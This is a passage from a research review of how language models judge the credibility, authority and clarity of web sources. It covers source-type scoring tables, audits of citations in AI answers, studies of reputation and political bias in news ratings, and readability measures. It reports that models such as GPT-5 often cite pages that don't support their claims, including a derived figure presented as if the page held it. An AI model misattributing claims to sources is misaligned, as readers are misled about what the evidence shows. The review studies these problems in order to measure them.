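A company gets a 2 on science because its commercial interests may bias how it interprets findings. It gets a 3 on travel, where its pages contain useful product details despite the sales pitch. Forums get a 1 on medicine because anonymous contributors are not clinically accountable, but a 5 on programming, where users test one another's code and say which software version it works with.

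The table measures how well a type of source suits a subject, which depends on usefulness, incentives and timeliness as well as expertise. Research papers drop to a 3 on shopping and travel because they rarely help with a practical decision, and official programming documents get a 4 partly because they may lag behind current practice.

The researchers set the scores themselves, drawing on the CRAAP checklist and on Google's stricter standard for health and money. They then asked 100 people, ten per subject, to rate the six source types for that subject from 1 to 5. For seven subjects, the raters were professionals or researchers in the field. For the other three (work and society, shopping and travel, and everyday life), they were graduate-level researchers. The average ratings correlated with the table at 0.94 and differed from it by a third of a point on average. No score differed by two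 points or more. This is good evidence that the table reflects specialists' opinions of each source type, but the raters didn't judge how much the writers of individual pages knew.

To use the table, GPT-4o-mini reads each page and its address, then picks a subject and a source type. On test samples of 200, it agreed with the majority of three people 83.5% of the time on subject and 83.0% on type. If the errors are independent, it gets both right about 69% of the time, although a wrong label often leads to the same score or a similar one. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, cited a fitness-app company's page about exercising after giving blood. GPT-4o-mini labelled the page a blog, which scores 1 on medicine, but the prompt defines a corporate blog post as a company page, which scores 2.

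The four invented pages would do as follows:

| Page | Domain authority with the .gov and .edu rule | Subject-and-type score |
|---|---|---|
| Student on black holes | 5 | 2 as a personal page, 5 if mistaken for an official one |
| Ministry on its tax cut | 5 | 5 |
| British university on asthma | No automatic score, probably 5 | 5 |
| Kidney specialist's blog | 3 or 4 | 1 |

The table handles the student's page better than the rule does, if the model identifies who wrote it. The prompt defines official content as material an institution formally issues in its own name, but it also lists .edu as an example of an official address, so the model could classify the student's page as official or not. The British university does well because the prompt also lists .ac addresses.

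The ministry still gets full marks. *Verified Misguidance* has a second table that compares what the user wants with the page's purpose, which could catch the problem. An opinion piece cited for a factual question gets a 1 there, but the prompt counts government announcements as reporting, which gets a 4.

The table treats the kidney specialist least fairly. Its stated reason for giving medical blogs a 1 is that they spread unverified claims without editorial or clinical oversight. That may be true of most health blogs, but it is a poor reason to give a specialist the same score as an anonymous forum user. The magnesium post gets a 2 because it is a company page on medicine, and it would still get a 2 if a professor of sleep medicine had written it. A grader could start from the table's score and adjust it for credentials that it can confirm elsewhere, since a page may list false ones.

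### What the table found in AI answers

In March and April 2026, the researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored 761,495 citations from the answers. Of these, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to companies, 17.5% to official bodies and 8.8% to research papers.

Overall, 27.1% of the citations scored 1 or 2, which *Verified Misguidance* counts as unsuitable. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% in the other subjects. Part of this gap comes from the design of the table, which gives three of the six source types a 1 or 2 in medicine but gives none below 3 in shopping and travel or everyday life.

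The true share could be higher or lower than 27.1%, also because the researchers couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the original citations. They treat their figure as a lower bound because forums and blogs blocked their program most often. But PDFs and office files made up about a quarter of the failures, and the missing PDFs came mostly from research and official sources. Forums also get a 5 on programming, so leaving them out removes some good citations.

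A separate check compared each cited page with the sentence that cited it. In 30.6% of cases, the page didn't contain the claim or had only loosely related material. The models that chose the most suitable sources often did badly on this check:

| Model | Citations from official bodies | Unsuitable sources | Claims the page didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

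An answer can therefore cite a well-qualified source and still be unfaithful to it. But some of the verdicts counted in the 42.3% are harsh. GPT-5 cited a CDC page for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The grader called this fabricated because the figure wasn't on the page. However, the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of about 99.4%. GPT-5 didn't invent the figure, though it should have said that it had calculated it.

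Differences between companies account for 96% of the variation in source suitability among the ten models. *Verified Misguidance* takes this as a sign that each company's search system matters more than the model writing the answer. A comparison of two Perplexity models supports this. The reasoning model had far fewer unsupported claims than the standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but about the same share of unsuitable sources (31.5% against 30.0%). The researchers couldn't give one company's search system to another company's model, which would have been a more direct test.

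Depending on the model, 71.3% to 96.1% of answers that cited sources had at least one citation that failed on source type, purpose or support for the claim. Models that cite more pages per answer have more chances to fail, so these percentages are a poor way to rank models.

### Can a model recognise authority from a name?

A grader that has no lookup table and can't see the page must judge a source by its name. *AuthorityBench* tests this on 10,000 web domains, using PageRank scores from 0 to 9 as the answer key. A second test covers 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, and uses the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on each as the answer key.

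Both keys measure prominence. The prompt for the second test defines authority partly as fame, which something like a film can have without any expertise. PageRank has a similar weakness, as the gossip sites in Dong and colleagues' study showed. *AuthorityBench* concedes that a respected academic blog may have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator and still be more authoritative on its subject.

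The researchers tested five open-weight models in several ways. Besides scoring one domain or choosing between two, a model could score two together, rank a list of ten or score all ten together. The researchers ran each version with the domain name alone and again with text from the site. Spearman correlations with PageRank for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

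| Task | Qwen3-8B, name only | Qwen3-8B, with text | Qwen3-32B, name only | Qwen3-32B, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Choose between two | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Score two together | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Rank ten | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Score ten together | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

When the models see only names, the choice of method greatly affects the smaller model's results but hardly changes the larger model's. Qwen3-8B often wrote free text instead of choosing A or B, which helps explain its result of 0.15. Scoring pairs gives the best results for both models, but ordering ten domains this way takes 35 calls, even with a shortcut that skips some comparisons, while scoring them as a list takes one. A researcher with thousands of sites would lose little by scoring them in lists.

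*AuthorityBench* reports mixed results from giving the model page text, although its abstract says that text consistently makes judgments worse. Text hurts most when the model reads ten pages at once, probably because there is too much material to compare. It makes little difference when Qwen3-32B scores one domain at a time. On pairs with similar PageRank scores, text raised that model's accuracy in choosing the more authoritative domain from 37% to 73%. Guessing would get 50%, so the 37% without text is strangely low, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

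The models also gave government sites much higher scores than PageRank did. On average, .gov domains scored almost 9.0 with Qwen3-14B and 5.7 with PageRank. Qwen3-32B gave a 9 to the education department of Xinjiang, China, which has a PageRank of 2. *AuthorityBench* counts this as a success for the model and a failure of PageRank, because few sites link to a local government office even when it is the official source.

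The scores for social media don't fit that explanation, though it is reasonable. Without page text, Qwen3-14B gave social media domains an average of 8.4, only slightly below its average for government sites, probably because their names are well known. With text from the sites, the average fell to 7.6, so reading the page helped here.

Even a rough sense of authority can be useful. In one test, the researchers collected 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed PageRank. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly when given all ten pages, 52% when given only the page it rated most relevant, and 77% when given only the page whose address it rated most authoritative. All five models did better when the page was chosen by authority than by relevance. The test favours this approach, because the researchers picked topics prone to misinformation and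 deliberately mixed prominent sites with obscure ones. The gain would probably be smaller for a search that returns ten respectable pages.

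## Does the model judge the page or recall the site's reputation?

Suppose Reuters and an unknown website publish the same article, word for word. A grader that judged only the text would give both copies the same reliability score, while one that relied on the site's reputation would score the Reuters copy higher, possibly without using the text at all.

In address-only grading, the model sees only a domain name or URL, so it must base its score on what it learned about the site in training or on clues in the name. In full-page grading, it also sees the text, but the text usually includes the outlet's name, so the model can still use the site's reputation. Whether it judges the page or the reputation matters little for a typical Reuters article, but it matters a lot for a new site with no reputation yet or a bad page on a good site.

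### Rating 7,523 news sites by name

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how well models rate news sites from their addresses. The paper's February 2025 version covers nine models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

The prompt contained a domain such as reuters.com and instructions to rate its credibility from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. A model that didn't know the site was supposed to answer −1. The prompt did not define credibility or list any criteria.

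The reference ratings came from a list that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2023. It combines six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes Media, into one score per site. Yang and Menczer kept the 7,523 sites that also appeared in a 2022 ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites, because many of the others were no longer active.

All nine models gave Reuters 0.9 or more. Over the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.45 for o1-mini and the smallest Llama to 0.55 for GPT-4o. When Yang and Menczer included every site that each model had rated, GPT-4o and GPT-4 reached 0.62. That is still well below the correlation of 0.81 that Lin and colleagues found between two sets of human ratings, NewsGuard's and MBFC's, though they used Pearson's measure, which compares the scores themselves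 instead of their ranks.

Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. GPT-3.5, an older model, also reached 0.50, and o1-mini did poorly although OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering.

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models. Yang and Menczer suggest that each model summarises descriptions of a site from its training data, and that companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right.

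A rough calculation shows how little averaging the ratings of similar models helps. If each of k models correlates with the experts at v, and the models correlate with one another at r, their average rating correlates with the experts at about v√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)). With nine models, v = 0.50 and r = 0.79, the result is 0.55, hardly better than one model. If the models made independent errors, r would be only 0.25 and the average would reach 0.87. (The formula is for Pearson correlations, so both results are approximate.) Asking more models of the same kind therefore does little to correct a mistaken reputation.

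### Sites the model doesn't know

Each company's larger models answered −1 more often than its smaller ones. All nine models rated fewer of the less popular sites, as expected if the ratings come from memory. The Llama models rated more sites than the OpenAI and Gemini models, but this did not indicate greater knowledge.

Yang and Menczer manually checked all nine models' answers for 200 random sites and counted how often a model attributed a site to the wrong organisation or rated a site it had failed to identify. Smaller models made more of these clear mistakes than larger ones from the same company, and o1-mini made the most.

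None of the nine models correctly identified aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but six gave it a good rating. Five mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated it 0.8 or 1. The sixth, o1-mini, described an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered −1.

An invented explanation can be very detailed. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, from July 2026, includes answers from Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, about sites it had not encountered in training. Gemma 3 falsely described gooddaytemple.com as a food and clothing charity in Temple City, California, with a public list of board members and a four-star charity rating. The answer reads as if the model had visited the site, so a user who checked only whether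 the explanation sounded reasonable would have accepted it.

A site's popularity had no clear effect on how closely the models' ratings matched the experts'. This is surprising if the models rely on memory, since they should recall famous sites better. One possible reason is that the comparison leaves out sites the models declined to rate, including many obscure ones they would have rated wrongly. If so, a grader that must rate every site would make more errors on obscure sites.

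### What the homepage adds

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (October 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave models the homepage as well. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They started with 7,715 English-language news sites rated by NewsGuard. Many were inactive or blocked automatic downloads, which left 2,286 homepages that all six models classified. Of these, 1,188 came from outlets NewsGuard calls reliable and 1,098 from outlets it calls unreliable.

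The study's preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), includes the full prompt, with an instruction to label the outlet "reliable" or "unreliable" based solely on the contents of the page. The prompt doesn't define either word. The model also returns the outlet's political orientation and three lists of keywords.

The six models flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These errors would do more harm in a typical search than in this collection, where almost half the outlets are unreliable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sites are reliable. A model that rejects 35% of those loses 315 reliable sites. Even if it also catches all 100 unreliable ones, about three quarters of the sites it rejects are reliable.

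Loru and colleagues also compared the labels with MBFC's credibility ratings for 916 of the outlets. The models were often more than 90% accurate for outlets that MBFC rates high or low, but they diverged on those rated medium. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini split them more evenly. Neither label fits a middling outlet, so these are not necessarily mistakes. The differences mostly reflect where each model set the cutoff between the two labels, which the prompt did not specify.

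The most relevant result for the choice between address-only and full-page grading comes from a rerun with the URL alone:

| Model | F1 from the address | F1 from the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.79 |

If "reliable" counts as the positive class, a program that always answers "reliable" gets a baseline F1 of 0.68 on this collection. The address raised Gemini's F1 0.10 above this baseline, and the page added another 0.08. For GPT-4o mini, the address added 0.09 and the page only 0.02.

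These gains don't show how much the page's content helps on its own, because the homepage normally includes the outlet's name. The address-only prompt also lacked an "unknown" option, so the models had to guess about outlets they didn't recognise. That may have lowered the address-only scores and made the page look more useful than it is for well-known sites.

### Do the ratings favour one political side?

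A model that relies on reputation may also pick up the political opinions of the people who wrote about the site. Yang and Menczer tested this on 2,683 sites, using data from an earlier project that had matched more than half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and measured whether Democrats or Republicans shared each site more. They subtracted each site's expert rating from the model's rating, then compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

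With the ordinary prompt, all nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini significantly favoured left-leaning sites. Yang and Menczer then added a sentence giving the model a political identity. Every model favoured right-leaning sites as "a Republican", and every model but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones as "a Democrat". As "an Independent", five models showed no significant slant and four leaned left, but less than they did as "a Democrat".

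The Independent role also brought all nine models closer to the experts than the ordinary prompt did. Averaging the ratings from the three roles worked about as well, but it takes three calls instead of one. Yang and Menczer describe the improvement from these methods as limited, but the Independent role is still worth testing because it adds only one sentence to the prompt.

Loru and colleagues found a similar slant with homepages. They repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard verdict. Among reliable outlets, all six models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues doubt that this reflects partisan preference. They think extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models confuse ordinary right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar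 words.

The size of the slant is hard to measure because left-leaning sites have higher expert ratings on average in Yang and Menczer's data. Suppose experts give a left-leaning site 0.8 and a right-leaning site 0.4, and a model that ignores politics but uses more of the scale gives them 0.9 and 0.3. Subtracting the expert ratings leaves +0.1 and −0.1, which looks like a left slant. Loru and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing outlets with the same NewsGuard verdict, but the reliable right-leaning outlets could still score closer to NewsGuard's 60-point cut-off than the left-leaning ones. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with equal expert scores would be better. Measuring the effect of assigning the model a role avoids this problem, because the sites and expert ratings stay the same while the role changes.

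The reference ratings can also depend on an outlet's politics. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, argue that MBFC's data are the opinions of a single person and lack the rigour that research needs. They also note that MBFC awards up to three credibility points for political centrism. An outlet slightly to the left or right gets two points, and an outlet clearly on either side gets one.

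A centrist outlet with "High" factual reporting (three points) and medium traffic (one point) scores 7 with MBFC and gets "High Credibility", while a left-wing or right-wing outlet with the same reporting and traffic scores 5 and gets "Medium Credibility". A model that judged them only on accuracy would disagree with MBFC about one of them. MBFC also deducts one or two points if an outlet's country has little press freedom, regardless of the outlet's own record. The deduction for political position is the same on both sides, so it can't explain why models rate right-wing outlets more harshly. But a grader can come closer to MBFC's ratings by penalising strong opinions, even in accurate articles.

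### Are the models only matching patterns?

Loru and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that models reproduce expert verdicts through word associations and statistical regularities, without evaluating the evidence as a person would. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. They write in the abstract that models "may" work this way, but state it more firmly in their conclusions.

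Their first piece of evidence is that models do fairly well from the address alone. This does show recall, but reputation is itself evidence of reliability. An outlet that has reported accurately for decades will probably continue to, and a media expert asked about reuters.com would also answer from memory. The result also doesn't show that models ignore a page they are given, and Gemini became more accurate when given the homepage.

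A homepage also leaves out much of what NewsGuard's analysts consider. It can't show whether an outlet repeatedly publishes false stories or corrects its errors, which together account for 34.5 of NewsGuard's 100 points. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why models reject reliable outlets. They may have made the problem worse by removing navigation elements, where many sites link to their corrections policy and ownership details. A careful human would also struggle to approve an unfamiliar outlet on so little evidence.

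The second piece of evidence is the three lists of keywords each model gave: reasons for its label, words from the page that had influenced it, and a summary of the page. The reasons included "neutral tone" and "factual reporting" for reliable outlets, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. Words from unreliable pages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and right-leaning terms were more common there than on reliable pages. The summaries of reliable and unreliable pages overlapped a lot, so the outlets covered similar topics and differed more in how they presented them.

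Lists like these can't show how the model reached its rating. A careful reader who found a page sensational would also write "sensationalism". As in SourceBench, the rating comes before the keywords in the output, so the model may have picked keywords to fit a rating it had already chosen. To test whether "deep state" lowers a rating, a researcher would have to add the phrase to a reliable homepage, or delete it from an unreliable one, and run the model again.

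The third piece of evidence is an experiment that gave people and model agents the same task. Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing news. Each participant chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and then rated six Italian news sites after browsing the homepage and up to two articles. The criteria were:

- factual accuracy
- author accountability
- ownership transparency
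- manipulative language
- diversity of perspectives
- professional writing

Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, followed the same steps. One agent chose the criteria, two collected the pages, five each scored one criterion from 1 to 5, and the last gave the verdict. The scales had descriptions only at the ends. For author accountability, 1 meant "no author information" and 5 meant "all author information".

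Because some downloads were blocked, the agents and the human raters had only 27 sites in common. The agents flagged every unreliable site, but they also rated as unreliable 77% of the sites that people had judged reliable. The human verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents put ownership transparency in their top three, whereas people often put it last and gave more weight to language and writing style.

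This shows that the agents and the participants behaved differently, but it is poor evidence that only the people exercised judgement. The participants did no better than chance against NewsGuard, and they had at most about three minutes per site because the whole session took 15 to 20 minutes. Loru and colleagues point out that the agents' emphasis on ownership is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. The agents caught every unreliable site, but so would any grader that rejects almost everything. They also chose their criteria before seeing any page, so the rankings show which criteria the model rates as important in general. The agents may have used other evidence when they scored the sites.

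These results fit the pattern-matching explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the models combined a remembered reputation with what the page showed. Telling the two apart requires changing the outlet's name while keeping the article the same.

### The same article under different names

In *Brand-as-Memory* (July 2026), Liao and Cao tested whether an outlet's name affects how credible it seems to vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, each with the name of one of eight outlets at the top, from the New York Times to the National Enquirer. They then asked the models whether the page came from a credible, trustworthy news source and measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No".

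The measure is a log-odds score. Zero means "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the average was +6.32 for the New York Times (a "Yes" about 99.8% of the time) and −4.59 for the National Enquirer (about 1%). The model's ranking of the outlets had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, although with only eight outlets the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

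Part of this range may come from page design. Liao and Cao gave the four high-credibility outlets a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid layout. But the Daily Mail scored +1.48 and the National Enquirer −4.59 with the same tabloid layout, so the name also had a large effect.

Liao and Cao next wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the approximate chance of a "Yes", were:

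| Outlets | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| High-credibility | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Low-credibility | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

Better sourcing raised the score by about 3.2 points under both respected and distrusted names, so the model used the content. But a poorly sourced article under a respected name still scored higher than a well-sourced one under a distrusted name. Liao and Cao estimate that the name counted about 1.8 times as much as the content.

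That ratio may not hold for other outlets or articles. The New York Times and the National Enquirer are far apart in reputation, while the two versions of an article differed only in sourcing and tone. An article full of false claims might have changed the score much more. The question also asked about the news *source*, so the outlet's identity was relevant to a correct answer. Liao and Cao report that the effect of the name persisted across five wordings of the question, though its size varied.

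When asked directly, the model could tell whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, and its answers hardly changed with the outlet. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the influence of the outlet's name by 89%. Answers to narrow questions about what is on the page therefore seem much less affected by reputation than answers to general questions about credibility.

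Liao and Cao also copied the model's internal state from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, one layer at a time. Copying from the early layers changed almost nothing, but between layers 19 and 21 of 28 the answer began to follow the copied name. Copying the state for well-sourced or poorly sourced content worked equally well at the same layers. This suggests that the model combines reputation and content into a single judgement of credibility, with reputation often having the larger effect. This experiment is better evidence than keywords because Liao and Cao changed the internal state and observed the effect on the answer.

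The outlet's name counted for more than the page's content in five of the seven models in the study. The ratio of the name's influence to the content's ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across all seven. A web address alone counted for more than the content in four models. This matters for graders such as the one in SourceBench, which receives the page's address in every call. The author's name had at most 0.55 times the influence of the content in every model.

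### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The seven models in that experiment are small, and none is from 2026. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) studied 12 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its agents searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers, then chose from the results. The study therefore covers which results the agents chose and doesn't include credibility scores.

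Song and colleagues compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites to others. Ten favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

The study also paired results where only one met an extra requirement, and looked at cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

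Some of this preference may be sensible. The models in Song and colleagues' study judged each result from its title and a short extract, and a site's name may carry useful information that the extract leaves out, such as how easily a customer can cancel a booking. But every model chose the same content more often under the name of a site it preferred than under the name of one it avoided. Hiding the site's identity or supplying missing information weakened the preference. A grader that sees only a search extract is therefore more likely to rely on the site's reputation than one that sees the whole page.

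Studies disagree about whether instructions can remove a model's preference for certain sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) found that this preference sometimes completely outweighs content and that simple prompts often fail to prevent this. Song and colleagues reduced the preference with a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions, and Liao and Cao's instruction removed most of it in one model. The studies used different models and tasks, so researchers should test any such instruction on the model they plan to use as a grader.

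### Rating a site with its name hidden

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* includes the closest thing to a repeat of Yang and Menczer's test on a 2026 model. GPT-5.5 classified 60 sites as low, medium or high credibility from its existing knowledge. Its labels matched MBFC's ratings, which put 20 sites in each class, 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Thirty of the sites were new and thirty were established, so the test was hard for a model relying on memory. The result isn't comparable with Yang and Menczer's correlation of 0.50, which compares rankings rather than measuring the share of correct labels.

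The researchers' own method did much better, with 92% correct, even though it wasn't given the sites' names. It uses Llama 3.3 to label each article for factual accuracy, political bias, propaganda and a misleading headline, and checks accuracy against Google search results. It then combines the labels for all of a site's articles and feeds them into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that gives the final rating.

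Recent articles count for more in a site's rating. An article from the site's latest year has a weight of 1, one from the year before 1/2, and one from two years before 1/3. This makes sense for a site that has improved or declined, but it can give one article too much influence. For example, act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016, so the newest article accounted for 71% of the total weight. When Llama wrongly labelled that article factual, the site's rating rose from medium to high.

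Small samples caused other mistakes. The collection's only Fox News article was factual and neutral, so the method rated the outlet high, although MBFC rates it low. Among the results the researchers examined for errors, no site with eight or more articles got the wrong rating. They recommend using more than eight recent articles.

The new method has an advantage in the comparison with GPT-5.5 because its decision tree was built using MBFC's ratings of the other sites, so it could learn where MBFC separates low, medium and high. GPT-5.5 had to guess what the three labels meant. In a separate test on the full collection, GPT-5.5 received each site's name and up to five of its articles and was right 58.9% of the time. That is only slightly better than its result from memory, but the two tests used different sites, so the difference doesn't measure how much reading the articles helped.

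The sites' names may not have been completely hidden either. Llama could not identify the 60 sites from the text of their articles, but the fact-checking step also gives it Google results for each article, which could include the original page or a fact-check that names the outlet. Even so, the 92% suggests that the content of several articles can support a domain rating for a new site, which has no reputation to recall.

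Researchers can measure how much reputation influences their grader by scoring a sample of pages three times: as published, with the publisher's name and address removed, and with another publisher's name in their place. If the magnesium post's reliability score rises from 3 to 4 under the name of a national health agency, the extra point comes from reputation. Whether that is a fault depends on the criterion. A publisher's identity is legitimate evidence of expertise and, to a lesser extent, of reliability. The clarity score should stay the same, because changing the name doesn't make the sentences easier to read.

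## How are clarity and marketing content scored, and can they be told apart?

Clarity can mean readable sentences, an orderly explanation or an unobstructed layout. A page can have one of these without the others. Its sentences may be short and plain but arranged in a confusing order, or a pop-up may cover a well-organised article.

A grader that receives only extracted text can judge the sentences well. It can usually judge the order of ideas too, for example by checking whether the page defines a term before using it and how soon it answers its main question. But extraction can drop headings or turn a table into a string of numbers. It also removes most of the layout, including font sizes, colours and pop-ups, and leaves only traces such as the word "ADVERTISEMENT" between two paragraphs. A screenshot would restore some of this, but it wouldn't show that a video plays automatically.

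### Model ratings and readability formulas

Researchers have studied readable sentences far more than the other two, mostly with formulas. Flesch Reading Ease, one of the best known, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and a higher score means easier text. A page with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets 65, and one with 25 words and 1.7 syllables gets 38. Shuffling the page's sentences would leave the score unchanged, so the formula can't measure whether an explanation is orderly.

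Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared readability formulas and language models with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch Reading Ease had a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with the human ratings. Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which uses the same two averages (words per sentence and syllables per word) but weights them differently, had a correlation of 0.16. Five open-weight language models had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. The models' figures may be slightly high because they come from the best of three prompts on a small collection.

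One of the summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. People gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above, probably because of its long medical terms. The summary also defines the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers but doesn't improve the formula scores. The best prompt specified an adult reader from the general population and ruled out using a readability formula. Naming the reader matters because a page that is clear to kidney specialists can baffle their patients.

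In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) also found that a model beat the formulas on five English datasets. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of texts two sets of scores put in the same order. Llama 3.3, choosing between elementary, high school and graduate level, scored 0.49 to 0.73, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for Flesch Reading Ease. When people explained their ratings of 90 explanations, they most often mentioned wording, but also examples and analogies, the amount of detail, and the stage at which schools teach the topic.

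The same study also tested two smaller models. One was trained to rate whether a text was coherent, grammatical and well phrased, and its scores had almost no relation to the human ratings. The other was trained to rate how much expertise a text demands, and it matched them nearly as well as Llama did. Most of the texts were competently written, so they differed mainly in difficulty. Because the results depend so much on how clarity is defined, a clarity criterion should specify whether a well-written but difficult page gets a high score.

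The models' advantage disappeared on a wider range of texts. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, used 14 datasets in six languages, from single sentences to whole articles. With a plain request for a score, the models averaged 0.595, and the best formula for each dataset averaged 0.599. (These averages combine correlations from 11 datasets with the share of correct comparisons from the other three.)

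Grossman and Chen then added level descriptions to the prompt wherever the human raters had used a standard scale of language proficiency. They also replaced the model's single answer with a probability-weighted average, so a model that gives a 60% chance to a 3 and a 40% chance to a 4 scores the text 3.4. This breaks many ties. These two changes produced most of the gain, raising the models' average to about 0.71. Combining the models' scores with the formula's, which takes almost no extra computation, raised it to 0.74.

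Newer models haven't settled the contest. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested five recent open-weight models. The best set-up used Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, which reasoned before answering and saw one sample text for each level. Its Spearman correlations with the human levels were:

| Texts | Best formula | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| News rewritten for US school grades | 0.95 | 0.79 |
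| News rewritten for learners of English | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| English texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Slovenian schoolbooks | 0.44 | 0.75 |

On the three English collections, the best readability formula was average sentence length. Its score of 0.95 is partly an artefact, because editors simplified those news articles largely by shortening sentences.

The model was much better at ordering texts by difficulty than at naming their level. On a sample of the US school-grade articles, with no sample texts in the prompt, its correlation was 0.89 but its F1 score for the exact grade was only 0.04. A researcher could use such ratings to judge which of two pages is easier, but not to confirm that a page suits ten-year-olds. Individual ratings were also unstable, as running the best set-up twice on the same 567 texts, on different hardware, changed 23% of the answers.

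A score that correlates highly with human ratings can still be a poor predictor of how easily people read a page. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading Guardian articles in original and simplified versions. It tested whether larger improvements in a text's readability score went with larger improvements in reading ease, such as less time spent on each word. Readability formulas, commercial school-reading systems and language models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all predicted the improvements in reading ease poorly.

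The best predictor was usually surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated it with a language model a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.3, yet it was usually more useful than Llama 3.3's ratings. The test is demanding, though, because it compares two versions of the same passage, while a grader usually compares pages that differ much more.

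Polished writing may also mislead models. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports readability ratings from six models for every abstract at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. The ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose sharply, while readability as measured by formulas declined steadily throughout. The paper attributes the rise to the surface fluency of text written with AI assistants. That is plausible, but the abstracts might also have become easier to read in ways that the formulas miss. Only human ratings of old and new abstracts could settle the question.

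### The signals of marketing

Marketing leaves more varied traces than difficult sentences do, and each can mislead a grader:

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Call to buy | "Order today" or a discount code | A charity's "Donate now" looks similar |
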